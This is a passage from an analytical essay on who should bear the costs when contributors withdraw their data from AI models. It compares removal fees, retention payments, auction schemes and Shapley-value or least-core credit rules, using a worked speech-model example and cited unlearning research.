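Cui and Cheung count the developer's profit and the contributors' payoffs, but not the benefit to people who use the model. Users affect the calculation only when lower accuracy reduces the developer's profit. Cui and Cheung leave the case of contributors who also use the model to future work.

Because the service is free, the developer's only expense when C leaves the speech model is the 15 for retraining, so a fee that repaid the developer would be 15. If C values erasure at 25, C would pay the fee and leave. C would be 10 better off, the developer would break even and the users would lose 30, an overall loss of 20. Free removal produces the same overall loss, so the fee would not reduce it, and the ten minority-dialect users would receive none of the money.

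A defender could raise α until it included the users' losses as well as the developer's. The fee would then be right if someone could measure those losses, but the money would still go to the developer unless a law directed it onwards. Raising α would not fix the other simplification in the accuracy curve, which depends on how many items people remove but not on whose they are. Cui and Cheung assigned the digits at random, so nobody in the simulation held the only examples of a seven, and a single fee for everyone makes sense there. In the speech model, A's departure causes a loss of 20 and C's a loss of 30, so a common fee of 25 is wrong for both. If A valued erasure at 22, A would stay although leaving would do more good than harm. If C valued it at 27, C would leave although leaving would do more harm than good. Separate fees would fix this by charging the minority-dialect speaker 50%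 more than the majority-dialect speaker.

Cui and Cheung (2025) published a journal version of their paper, and Han and colleagues describe the newer model, in which contributors also use the AI model. Each contributor now gains from the privacy of the data they remove, receives money for the data they leave in, and loses θ times the drop in accuracy that everyone's removals cause together, where θ measures how much that person depends on the AI model. The direction of payment has changed too, and Cui describes the work as compensating people for data they have not taken back. The new scheme also sets a separate price for each person, so the developer has to know everyone's λ and θ, which Han and colleagues consider infeasible under privacy law.

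Using the model gives a contributor a reason to stay, but usually a weak one. If C were one of the ten minority-dialect users, C would lose 2.4 by leaving, and other people would lose the other 27.6. Han and colleagues found hardly any effect in their simulation. Contributors who cared least about accuracy agreed to leave in about 75 percent of their data, and those who cared most agreed to leave in about 73 percent. But they had set θ between 0 and 5, against a weight of 1,500 for the developer, so the ten contributors together had about one sixtieth of the developer's stake in accuracy. In the speech model, the users have the whole stake in accuracy. The newer calculations still leave out people who use a model without having given it any data.

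### Putting a price on a right

The efficiency argument measures what erasure is worth to people by what they would pay for it, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose C has 10 to spare and is hiding from a violent former partner who could recognise C's voice in the recordings. If the fee is 30, the recordings stay in the model. The argument then counts erasure as worth less than 30 to C, even though C cannot afford the fee. Neither Cui and Cheung nor Han and colleagues include limits on what contributors can afford, so their totals don't reflect this problem.

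The law in Europe and California already bars charging individuals such a fee, so defenders of fees would need to change it. They could point out that courts charge people to bring a claim but waive the fee for those who cannot pay. A waiver would help C, but it would remove the fee's main benefit for everyone who qualified, since they could again withdraw without facing the cost.

Fees could also shrink the pool of data by discouraging people from joining. Suppose C, who gets nothing for contributing, thinks there is a one-in-five chance of someday wanting to leave badly enough to pay a fee of 30. The fee adds an expected cost of 6 to joining, so C may reasonably decline. The users then lose 30 for certain, whereas with free withdrawal they would have lost 6 on average.

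The claim that developers need a fee before they will unlearn honestly is partly right about the problem. AI operators routinely fail to comply with deletion requests, as Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governing AI Forgetting*. But a fee doesn't solve this. The contributor cannot see inside the model, so a developer could take the fee, change nothing and save the cost of retraining too. Somebody has to check, which is why Lin and colleagues study how a regulator should audit for compliance. Audits and penalties good enough to catch a developer that takes the fee and does nothing should also catch one that does nothing without a fee.

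Removal fees look much more reasonable between organisations. If C is a radio station that licensed its archive to the developer, it has no privacy right of its own at stake, can work out in advance what leaving would cost, and can ask for a better price in exchange for accepting the fee. Commercial contracts often include a charge for ending early. The users would still depend on the developer to pass the money on to them or spend it on replacement recordings.

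### Losing benefits instead of paying a fee

In a milder version of the view, contributors who withdraw are not charged, but they lose whatever the developer was providing in return for their data, such as payments or access to the model.

*Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023) proposes a stricter scheme. Users receive a reward for helping to train the model. If some of them later ask to leave, the developer offers money to those it most wants to keep, and a user who turns the offer down has to return the original reward. That user can't recover the effort they spent on training, so leaving makes them worse off than if they had never joined. Returning the whole reward may be fair when someone leaves the day after training, but it is harder to defend when a model trained on their data has been in use for three years.

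Ending future payments is easier to justify, because the developer stops paying for something it no longer has. It also fits California's law, which allows such payments.

Withdrawing access is a poor substitute. California's ban on giving worse service to people who use their rights is an obstacle, and exclusion would also take the most from the contributor whose departure does less damage. Once C's recordings are gone, the model is worth only 0.2 to a minority-dialect user, so a C who used it would lose only that much more by being shut out. If A were a majority-dialect user and left, the model would still be worth at least 0.7 to A, and A would lose all of that.

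Losing future payments makes C face the whole harm of leaving only if the payments were as large as the harm. Suppose the harm is 30 and C values erasure at 25. If C receives 10 for the year, C loses only 10 by leaving and still goes. If C receives 30, C stays, just as under a fee of 30, but this requires someone to have been paying C 30 all along.

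## The view that contributors should be paid to stay

C may decide at any time to withdraw the recordings. On this view, the people who gain from the recordings should therefore give C a retention payment, which is money for leaving data in the model.

C's recordings are worth 30 a year to the users of the speech model, leaving aside the cost of retraining for now. If erasure is worth 25 to C, paying C between 25 and 30 to stay makes both sides better off. At 28, C is 3 better off than by leaving, and the users are 2 better off than without the recordings. If erasure is worth 40 to C, the users would have to pay more than the recordings are worth to them, so C leaves.

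A removal fee of 30 leads to the same two decisions, but C now receives the money. The economist Ronald Coase gave the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If people can bargain at no cost, they will agree on whatever creates the most value, and who holds the right at the start affects only who pays.

Payments also don't put people off joining, as a fee can, because leaving stays free.

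The two rules give different results if C is hiding from a violent former partner and can't afford a fee of 30. Under retention payments, C can turn down the 30 and have the recordings erased. Coase's argument doesn't account for this difference because it depends on erasure being worth the same to C whether C has to buy it or already has it.

### A price that rises in steps

The developer does not know that erasure is worth 25 to C, and C has an incentive to claim 29. Han and colleagues address this with a price that rises in steps. The developer first works out how much data it wants to keep, given the accuracy it would lose and the time retraining would take. It then offers everyone a low price per item. Each contributor privately decides how many items to leave in at that price, and the developer pays for them. If the developer wants more, it raises the price by a fixed amount and asks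 again. It stops when it has enough data or when another item would cost more than it saves.

Contributors respond as they did to Cui and Cheung's fee. At a price of B per item, they remove λ/B − 1 items and leave in the rest. Someone with 6,000 items and λ = 12 leaves in almost nothing until the price passes 0.002, then leaves in more items as the price rises.

| Price per item | Further items left in | Payment |
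|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 0.004 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 0.005 | 600 | 3.0 |
| 0.006 | 400 | 2.4 |

If the developer stops there, it has paid 15.4 for 4,000 items. By the formula, the contributor has given up privacy worth about 13.2, so they gain about 2.2. If the developer had offered 0.006 from the start, the contributor would have left in the same 4,000 items and received 24, a gain of about 10.8. With the rising price, the developer gets the same data for over a third less, and the saving comes out of the contributor's gain.

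This helps explain a result from the first version of the scheme. *Buyer-Initiated Auction Mechanism for Data Redemption in Machine Unlearning* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2025) described the procedure as an auction and simulated it 1,000 times with contributors who cared only about privacy. The auction produced a higher total than Cui and Cheung's single price, but only because the developer gained more than the contributors lost.

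Contributors who knew the final price would wait for it. Han and colleagues prove that someone who can foresee the whole sequence should sell in a single round, since the same items fetch more money later and nothing else changes. In the practical version, people sell early only because they don't know when the developer will stop, and they would learn this if the developer repeated the process every year.

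Removing even one item makes retraining necessary, so the developer has a reason to try to buy all the data. Once it has enough, it keeps announcing higher prices without buying, and takes the rest only if every contributor agrees. The logarithm in the formula makes such agreement unlikely. The person in the table would want about 8.3 for the last item, more than a thousand times the price of the others.

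In the 2026 version, contributors may also use the model, as in Cui and Cheung's newer scheme, so each contributor's best choice depends on what the others do. If they can all see one another's sales, the game has only one stable outcome, which can be found by working backwards. The last seller chooses the best amount given what the others have sold, the seller before anticipates that choice, and so on to the first. Nobody expects real contributors to reason this way, but Han and colleagues use the outcome as a benchmark for contributors who see only the price.

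They compared seven rules over 5,000 simulated populations of ten contributors. The three extremes were free removal, no removal, and keeping everything while compensating everyone in full. The other four were a single fixed price, prices tailored to each person by a developer that knows everybody's preferences, and the rising price with either far-sighted or uninformed contributors. Tailored prices gave a total of 1,968, while the rising price gave 1,981 with far-sighted contributors and 1,977 with uninformed ones. The headline result, based on these totals, is that a developer who knows nothing about its contributors gets at least 99 percent of the benefit of knowing everything.

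Tailored prices did worse than the far-sighted version by under one percent. In theory they can't do worse, so the gap is either noise or a sign that the program missed the best tailored prices. The rising price also has the advantage of needing no estimates of what people want. When the developer's estimates were very inaccurate, the total from tailored prices fell by about 8 percent.

The 99 percent figure depends on contributors offering less data than the developer wants, which Han and colleagues consider the usual case. In their tests where contributors offered more data than the developer could use, the rising price reached only 61 percent of the total from tailored prices, because the developer could not tell whose data to turn down.

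The simulation also treats every item as equally useful, so paying every contributor the same price has the same problem as charging every contributor the same fee.

### When one departure leads to another

Keeping C can be worth more than 30 if C's departure would lead others to leave. If A would also leave, for example, the model's value would fall from 110 to 60, so the users should be willing to pay up to 50 to keep C.

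Ding and colleagues show how such chains could start in federated learning, where the remaining users do the work of removing data. In their payoff formula, that work grows with the square of how unusual the departing data is. They simulated ten users, seven of whom had already withdrawn all their data. When they made user 9's data fifty times as unusual, user 9 went from withdrawing nothing to withdrawing part of it. Users 8 and 10, who had each withdrawn some of their data, then withdrew the rest, leaving only part of user 9's data.

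The same group can also have two stable outcomes, where either everybody stays or everybody leaves. Ding and colleagues find that this happens when people's data is very varied, removal takes a lot of work, and privacy concerns are mild. Payment may not be necessary in such a group. If each person would stay as long as the others did, a believable assurance that the others are staying could be enough.

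Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, describe another way one withdrawal could lead to others. Users whose data resembles the departing data lose the most accuracy, up to 13.34 percent in the paper's experiments, which gives them less reason to stay. The experiments did not test whether anyone would leave because of this loss.

Ding and colleagues prove that allowing people to withdraw only part of their data can help prevent this, hurt or make no difference. It might help because someone who would otherwise withdraw everything could withdraw only half. A simplified version of their formula shows why the effect varies. Two contributors have 10 items each, and each one's payoff is the logarithm of the total number of items left in, minus a privacy penalty for each of their own. The first contributor's penalty is only 0.01 per item, so they always stay. The second's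 is 1/15.

| Second contributor | Items in the model | Second contributor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws nothing | 20 | 2.33 |
| Withdraws half | 15 | 2.37 |
| Withdraws everything | 10 | 2.30 |

If the rules forbid partial withdrawal, the second contributor keeps all their data in. If the rules allow it, the second contributor withdraws half and gains about 0.05, while the first loses 0.29. But at a slightly higher cost of 1/14, the second contributor would withdraw everything under a ban and keep 4 items in without one. Ding and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which building a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

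This matters for retention payments because the rising price depends on partial withdrawal. A rising price is safer when many people are close to leaving entirely than when most would have stayed anyway.

### Threats to leave

If a developer is known to pay people who ask to leave, even contributors who intend to stay have a reason to ask. Suppose erasure is worth only 2 to C, who has no intention of leaving. C might still be paid 29 to stay, and the payment would change nothing in the model. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) raises this as a problem for any such incentive.

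If A, B and C each threatened to withdraw separately, they could ask for 20, 20 and 30, a total of 70 out of the model's worth of 110. If A and B acted together, they could ask for 90, because the model would be worth only 20 without them. Han and colleagues argue that collusion is self-defeating because everyone in the group also suffers when accuracy falls, but this is true only of people who depend on the model, and A and B may never use it. Cianfarani and Cohen show theoretically that users who coordinate their deletion requests can have a greater effect on a model's behaviour than those who don't.

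An earlier paper by Ding and others, *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, removes the reward for bluffing. Users first choose among contracts that pay more for more data, and then train the model. Because anyone who leaves has to return that first reward, the retention payment is only

privacy cost + share of the removal work − reward already received.

If C received 10 for joining, values erasure at 25 and would have to do removal work costing 2, the payment is 17. If C stays, C receives 27 in all and bears costs of 27. If C leaves, C returns the 10 and ends with nothing. C is equally well off either way, so C gains nothing by falsely threatening to leave.

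In a simulation with 5,000 users, about 0.28 percent asked to leave. They tended to be people with high costs who had learned only during training how unusual their data was, and therefore how exposed. The developer paid about half of them to stay. This cut its costs by up to 11.59 percent compared with paying no one to stay, and by about 54 percent compared with planning the joining rewards without considering departures. According to the paper, these savings come at the users' expense.

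The scheme works because the developer already knows each user's costs, from the contract they chose and from the training, when it makes these payments. Few developers know this much about the people whose voices or photographs they collected. *A Truthful Incentive Scheme Based on Data Forgetting Game for Federated Unlearning* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds a zero-payment rule to restrain selfish users and reports that it works in simulation.

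The rising price avoids the difficulty because the developer pays for all data left in, so nobody needs to threaten to withdraw. But the developer then also pays for a great deal of data that people would have left in for nothing. To pay only for data that would otherwise be withdrawn, it would have to know who is bluffing.

### Paying those who carry out the removal

The remaining users in federated learning have a simpler claim to payment, since their devices do the work of a removal they didn't ask for. Shao and colleagues designed a scheme in which the developer offers each remaining user a price, and each user decides how much of their data to use in the removal. Users weigh the payment against the computation required and any drop in the model's accuracy on their own data.

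The tests used news articles and photographs, with ten simulated users, three of whom had left. In one of the news tests, the worst-hit remaining user lost 11.05 points of accuracy after full retraining, compared with about 1 point with the tailored payments and about 2 with equal payments for everyone. For the news articles, removal took 96.5 minutes on average, compared with 157.2 for retraining.

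The scheme deliberately rewards staying close to the original model, including its performance on the data of the people who left. Shao and colleagues measured the new model's accuracy on the remaining users' data, which cannot show whether the departed users' data still influences it. Some of the 10 points of accuracy may therefore come from data that should have been removed.

A developer may not need to pay everyone. In a version of the news test where users' data differed most, only four of the seven remaining users took part. In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) rank the remaining users by how much they contributed during training and how weakly their data is tied to that of the person leaving, and only the top few carry out the retraining.

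That saves money, but the payments don't go to the people whom the removal harms most. If the speech model worked this way and C left, the developer would pay majority-dialect speakers to do the work, and the ten minority-dialect users would lose 24 and receive nothing. The payments are wages for work, not compensation for a worse model, and it makes sense for the developer to pay them along with its other computing costs.

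### Who pays C

The developer gives the speech model away, so if C stays, the developer saves only the 15 that retraining would cost. Paying C all 15 would not be enough if C values erasure at 25. The users would have to pay the other 10.

Together, the 100 users gain 30 from C's recordings, so in principle they could cover the entire 25. If they shared it equally, each would pay 0.25, but a majority-dialect user gains only about 0.07 from the recordings and would be better off refusing. If they shared it in proportion to what they gain, each minority-dialect user would pay 2 and each majority-dialect user less than 0.06. The people worst served by speech technology would then pay 36 times as much as everyone else to keep the limited service they have. Each of them would also have a reason not to pay in the hope that the others would.

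A developer that charges for its model can more easily collect the money for retention payments, and a common fund could do so for free models. Without either, these payments mostly work for companies that lose revenue when their model gets worse.

A single payment also doesn't guarantee that the data will stay in. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, so C could accept 28 in January and leave in February. The developer would do better to rent the recordings, paying about 2.3 a month for as long as they stay in.

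The developer's 15 and the users' 30 add up to a maximum offer of 45, enough to keep a C who values erasure at 40. As with a fee that covers retraining, a model designed so that removing data is expensive can keep people in who would otherwise have left. But here the developer pays for its own bad design, and it can lower what C can demand by making removal cheap.

### Whether a paid choice is free

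World, formerly Worldcoin, shows how regulators might see retention payments. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, scans people's irises and gives them cryptocurrency in return. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered the company to suspend the payments. The authority reasoned that money can distort the decision to hand over biometric data, particularly where people's vulnerability would "make the weight of the payment offered even greater" (Biometric Update, *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*). The company said that it doesn't collect or store personal data, and appealed without success. Afterwards users of its app had trouble using its services, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025).

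In May 2025, Kenya's High Court likewise found that offering tokens for biometric data did not produce valid, voluntary consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court at Nairobi ruled on investigation into Worldcoin*. The American privacy group EPIC similarly argues that paying for data threatens everyone's ability to consent, especially that of people in need.

These cases concern payment for handing data over. C has already handed it over and loses nothing by refusing the money, so a retention payment seems milder. But it pays C not to use a legal right that exists partly for people who come to regret an earlier decision.

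Suppose two contributors face the same danger from a former partner. One has savings and turns down a payment of 28 to stay, while the other needs the money for rent and accepts. A model that relied on such payments would gradually be left with the data of people who can't afford privacy.

The best reply is that banning payment doesn't make the second contributor any richer. They would have their recordings back but still owe the rent, and they may be a better judge than a regulator of which problem is more urgent. This reply is persuasive for ordinary, low-risk recordings, but much weaker for an iris scan or a medical record, where the harm may come years later and nobody can estimate it at the time of payment.

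The terms of the payment also matter. A contributor who is paid monthly and can stop at any time is selling the use of their data one month at a time. If leaving means returning every payment, as in *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, a contributor who has already spent the money can't afford to leave. A rule meant to stop people from bluffing about leaving would then trap those with the least money, and European regulators could well treat it as a penalty for withdrawing consent.

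### People who never asked

Suppose erasure is worth 5 each to A and B and 25 to C, and only C asks to leave. C gets at least 25 for staying, while A and B get nothing, even though their recordings have been in the model just as long. Offering all three 25 would cost 75 to prevent a loss of 30. The rising price would pay A and B 5 each and C 25, for a total of 35, which is still more than the loss.

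A defender can say that the payment compensates people for a burden, as extra pay for night shifts does. C minds being in the model and the others hardly do, so C should get more. This is reasonable if everybody knows they could leave and has thought about it. In Han and colleagues' simulation, however, the developer keeps the data of people who don't know their rights and pays them nothing. The total benefit roughly doubled, from about 950 to 1,988, as the share of informed contributors rose from none to all. But a developer that counts only its own costs has a reason not to tell people about the offer.

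The law could require developers to make the offer to everyone, so that no one misses out because they don't know about it. This would not resolve the larger complaint that A, whose recordings add 20 to the model, receives only 5, or nothing, because A is easy-going about privacy. Anyone who thinks A should receive more because the recordings are useful needs a rule that pays contributors for what their data adds to the model, such as one based on the Shapley value, whether or not they have ever thought of leaving.

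## The view that gains and losses should follow contribution

On this view, anyone whose data makes a model more valuable has earned a share of that value in proportion to how much their data adds. Caring about privacy doesn't change a person's share, because their recordings help a speech model equally either way. Contributors who leave give up their share, and those who remain bear any further loss to the pool.

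One person's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on whose data the model already has. The speech model is worth 110 a year to its users. A's recordings alone would make a model worth 60, but they add only 20 to a model that already has B's and C's. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide what a group produces together, addresses this problem by starting from the worth of every possible subset of contributors. For the speech model, this runs from 0 with no recordings to 110 with all three sets. A rule then turns those figures into one share per contributor.

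The simplest rule gives each contributor their leave-one-out value, which is how much the finished model's worth falls when their data is removed. A and B get 20 each and C gets 30, for a total of 70, which leaves 40 of the model's 110 unassigned. This happens because A's and B's recordings overlap, so removing either one alone lowers the model's worth only a little. The sum can also exceed the model's worth. Once A has left, B's leave-one-out value is 70 and C's is 30, a total of 100 for a model worth 90.

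### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a better rule in 1953. If contributors join one at a time, the amount each adds to the group's worth depends on who has already joined. The rule credits each contributor with their Shapley value, which is the average of that amount over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
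|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Average | 41.67 | 41.67 | 26.67 |

The shares add up to 110. C gets the smallest share even though C's departure does the most damage, because A's and B's recordings are each worth a great deal whenever they arrive before the other's.

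With n contributors, and v(S) for the worth of a group S, the general formula for contributor i is

share of i = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, this fraction is 1/3 when nobody has arrived before A, 1/6 when only B has, 1/6 when only C has, and 1/3 when both have. A's share is therefore 60/3 + 20/6 + 70/6 + 20/3, or 41.67.

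Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this rule to machine learning under the name Data Shapley. Each source of data is a participant, and the worth of a group is the score of a model trained on that group's data. Calculating the values exactly requires training a model for every group, so in practice people estimate them.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Data Valuation Meets the Right to Be Forgotten in Model Markets*, call them balance, symmetry, zero element and additivity:

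- Balance: the shares add up to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Zero element: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the worth is the sum of two amounts, such as the benefit to majority-dialect speakers and the benefit to minority-dialect speakers, each contributor's share is the sum of what they would get for each amount separately.

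Only one rule meets these conditions, because any set of worths can be split in exactly one way into bonuses, each of which is added when all the members of a particular group are present. In the speech model, the bonuses are 60 for A, 60 for B and 20 for C. A and B together have a bonus of −40 because their recordings overlap. The bonus is 10 for A and C together, 10 for B and C together, and −10 for all three together.

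The four conditions determine every step of the calculation. The zero element condition gives people outside a group none of its bonus. Symmetry gives each member an equal part, and balance requires the parts to add up to the whole bonus. By additivity, each contributor's share is the sum of their parts, so A gets 60 − 20 + 5 − 3.33, which is again 41.67.

Leave-one-out meets symmetry, zero element and additivity, the only three conditions Ghorbani and Zou list, although they argue that it does not. It fails balance. Several alternatives to the Shapley value also meet the three conditions and fail balance. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which looks for the most robust rule of this kind, favours the Banzhaf value, the plain average of what a contributor adds to each group they could join. It gives A and B 42.50 each and C 27.50, which is 2.50 more than there is to share. The excess hardly matters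 for ranking data by quality, but it does for dividing money.

Additivity is the least obvious condition. The argument for it is that a model's score is usually a sum over many test cases, so working out the shares case by case should give the same result as working them out all at once.

Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on patient records from the UK Biobank, training models to predict who would develop cancer. Accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the highest-valued patients first, and it rose when they removed the lowest-valued ones. They also valued the 22 health centres that collected the records. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning its data made the model worse on average. They suggest this happened because older age was the strongest predictor elsewhere, but the Nottingham patients who developed the disease were not significantly older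 than those who didn't.

Taken literally, the view implies that Nottingham's patients would owe money for having donated their records, because their share is negative. Few people would defend that. The obvious fix is to raise negative shares to zero, but then the shares add up to more than the model is worth, so the positive ones have to be scaled down.

### Whether a group could do better alone

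Unlike the Shapley value, the core, another idea from cooperative game theory, takes into account whether contributors would be better off elsewhere. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the set of all divisions of the total in which no group receives less than it could produce on its own.

For the speech model the core is empty. A alone is worth 60, B alone is worth 60 and C alone is worth 20, so meeting these three claims alone would take 140. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) say in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* that the core is usually empty. For example, if every group is worth either everything or nothing, the core is empty unless some contributor is indispensable.

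The least core is the fallback when no division gives every group at least what it could produce alone. A group's complaint is the amount it could produce alone minus what its members receive, and the least core is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. A alone is worth 60, and B and C together are worth 90 without A. These add up to 150, which is 40 more than the 110 available, so the complaints of A and of the pair B and C always add up to 40. The larger of the two is smallest when both are 20, which means giving A 40. The same reasoning gives B 40, and C gets the remaining 30.

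| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Shapley | 41.67 | 41.67 | 26.67 | 110 | 21.67 |
| Least core | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 | 20 |

The least core gives up additivity in exchange for stability. The value of that trade depends on whether dissatisfied contributors could do better on their own. Te Hiku Media kept its Māori recordings and built its own speech recognition, so an outside company hoping to use them would have had to offer at least as much as the broadcaster could achieve alone. A volunteer who supplied one recording in a million has no such alternative, so the least core protects against a threat that volunteers like that can't make.

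Harris and colleagues use the least core for a different kind of system, in which a language model draws on web pages or other people's work while it prepares an answer. They use a second model to estimate how good the answer would have been with only some of the pages, and find shares close to the least core with about a tenth as many model calls as other methods. Withdrawal is simple in such a system because the developer can stop showing the model the page, without retraining anything. They also warn that wrong estimates for a tiny fraction of the groups can make it look as if some group's share must always fall short by half the total, even when a division that satisfies everyone exists.

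### What happens to the shares when someone leaves

When a contributor leaves, the remaining contributors' shares change as well.

| Shapley value | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 41.67 | 41.67 | 26.67 | 110 |
| C leaves | 40 | 40 | none | 80 |
| A leaves | none | 65 | 25 | 90 |

If C leaves, the total falls by 30. C's own share accounts for 26.67 of that, and A and B lose 1.67 each because their recordings were slightly more useful when combined with C's. If A leaves, B's share rises by 23.33 because B then has the only majority-dialect recordings. C's share falls by 1.67.

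C's departure therefore reduces A's share by exactly as much as A's departure would reduce C's. The American economist Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that this equality holds for any two participants under the Shapley value, and under no other rule that always divides the whole total. This is a good argument for using the Shapley value to settle accounts among contributors, since nobody can object that another person's exit affects them more than their own exit would affect that person. The least core is better for those who stay when C leaves, because A and B get 40 each before and after.

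The same averaging can divide the blame when several people leave at once. If A and B both withdraw, users lose 90, but the two leave-one-out values add up to only 40. Whoever leaves first causes a loss of 20 and the other a loss of 70, so each is responsible for 45 on average. The same rule splits a single retraining bill equally among the people whose withdrawals made it necessary.

All this assumes there is a pool of money to share. Suppose the developer pays every contributor a tenth of their Shapley value each year, 11 in total. When C leaves, the payments fall to 8. C loses 2.67, A and B lose about 0.17 each, and the developer saves 3. The users lose 30 and receive none of the money.

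When A leaves, B's payment rises from 4.17 to 6.50, so B has a reason to encourage A to go even though users lose 20. The developer's payments to contributors fall from 11 to 9, although it still has to pay for retraining.

Shares based on contribution would make C bear most of the loss from leaving only if the developer paid out the whole 110, and a developer that gives its model away doesn't have that money. If a developer paid out a tenth of the 110, C would lose 2.67 a year by leaving, so a C who values erasure at 25 would leave.

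The view fits much better when the contributors own the model. Suppose A, B and C are broadcasters who run the speech model together and sell access to it for its full worth. The 110 is then their income, so if C leaves, C loses 26.67 and A and B lose 1.67 each. They could also agree to split a retraining bill of 15 in proportion to their shares, with A and B paying 5.68 each and C paying 3.64. They would have to write this into their agreement at the start, because C will have left by the time the bill arrives.

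The view also implies that a departing contributor such as C should keep past payments, because C's recordings were adding to the model's worth when those payments were made.

### Credit in a model built from shards

The calculation changes when a developer has divided the data into shards, as in SISA training, so that a withdrawal affects only one small model. Suppose that A and B share one shard, that C has another, and that the worth of each group stays the same. If the shards are the participants, A and B's shard receives 85, the average of the 80 it adds when it comes first and the 90 it adds when it comes second. If the people are the participants, A and B receive a total of 83.33. A and B would naturally argue for counting shards, and C for counting people.

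Xia and colleagues remove the conflict with a version called the S-Shapley value, which counts only the orders in which the members of a shard join one directly after another. In the speech model, that rules out the orders A, C, B and B, C, A. Averaging over the other four gives A and B 42.50 each and C 25, so the totals for people and shards are consistent. They prove that this is the only rule that meets the four conditions once the conditions are adapted to shards.

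The adapted version of symmetry is weaker, however, because it guarantees equal pay for equal data only to people in the same shard. If the developer had put A and C together and left B alone, A would get 42.50, B 40 and C 27.50. B would get less than A for equally useful recordings because of a decision about file storage. C's share also varies by 2.50 depending on the arrangement. Xia and colleagues take the shards as given, but a developer who knows the formula could choose shards that favour some contributors. Random assignment, or assignment by an outsider, would prevent that.

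The S-Shapley value was tested on four small public datasets by removing the owners with the highest credit first, up to half the data, and retraining at each step. Accuracy fell further than when owners were chosen by ordinary Shapley values, leave-one-out, two other Shapley variants or at random. The difference was largest on data about cars and credit cards. The experiment shows that the method is good at finding the data a sharded model depends on, but the fairness of the resulting payments rests on the four conditions.

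Because people withdraw their data, Xia and colleagues also designed a way to update the credit without recalculating it from scratch. It estimates how much each share of the credit changes, and since the changes are smaller than the shares, it needs fewer samples for the same accuracy. When a whole shard left the credit card data, the update took about an hour. Recalculating everything took more than two hours with their faster sampling method and about fourteen with the basic one.

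### Credit that allows for departures in advance

Updating the shares makes people's income unpredictable, even when it takes little computation. B's share goes from 41.67 to 65 because of something A did, and in other cases people might have to return money. *DeRDaVa* (Tian, Sim and colleagues, 2023) proposes settling the credit once, at the start, based on each contributor's chance of staying. It calculates a contributor's share in every group that might remain, using the Shapley value or a similar rule, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each group is. The contributor's share is zero in any case where they have left.

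Suppose A and C are certain to stay and B has a 50% chance of leaving. Half the time all three remain, and half the time only A and C do.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three remain | 41.67 | 41.67 | 26.67 | 110 |
| Only A and C remain | 65 | none | 25 | 90 |
| Credit in advance | 53.33 | 20.83 | 25.83 | 100 |

The total is the model's expected value. A gets far more than B for equally useful recordings, partly because A's recordings help make up for the loss if B leaves. Multiplying each ordinary share by the contributor's chance of staying would ignore this and give A only 41.67.

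Tian and colleagues tested their method on small models. In an artificial dataset where two of the four sources held nearly the same data, one of the two got more than its ordinary score when it was likely to stay and the others might leave. In another test, they added 100 sources of wind data one by one, starting with the highest credit, and measured how accurate the model would be after the expected departures. Choosing at random did better at first, but their method overtook all the others as more data was added. They also simulated departures many times and recalculated the ordinary shares each time. The average nearly matched the credit set in advance, but that is close to true by definition.

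This approach depends heavily on estimates of how likely each contributor is to stay. Tian and colleagues suggest basing them on surveys, past behaviour or a kind of credit score that contributors would maintain by rarely leaving without a good reason. They accept that contributors could exaggerate how likely they are to stay. A developer could also set the probabilities low to save money or discourage people from leaving, so they want an independent inspector.

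A more basic objection is that this is a removal fee collected in advance. B loses half of the ordinary share for being likely to use a legal right, even if B never does. A contributor hiding from a violent former partner would be likely to leave and would therefore be paid little. In Europe, this would be hard to reconcile with the principle that people can withdraw consent without detriment.

Tian and colleagues are right that someone whose data will be available for ten years supplies more than someone who will leave after one. But a developer can reflect that by paying each month for the data still in the model. The payments would be the same on average, and nobody would need to predict when people will leave. However, the developer would have to recalculate the shares after each departure, which is the computation Tian and colleagues wanted to avoid.

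### Why a fair share can be a bad price

A Shapley value can reward past contributions fairly and still be the wrong payment for persuading people to stay. Suppose the developer offers Shapley values as retention payments. If erasure is worth 30 to A, A accepts 41.67 and stays, although A's recordings add only 20 to the model. Everyone together is then 10 worse off than if A had left. If erasure is worth 28 to C, C turns down 26.67 and leaves, although C's recordings add 30, for an overall loss of 2. Leave-one-out payments, 20 for A and 30 for C, would lead both to the right decision.

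But leave-one-out payments work only when one person at a time is considering leaving. If A and B each value erasure at 30, both turn down the payment of 20 and leave, and the model's value falls to 20. The best outcome is for one to leave and the other to stay, which gives a model worth 90 and a privacy loss of 30 for the person who stays.

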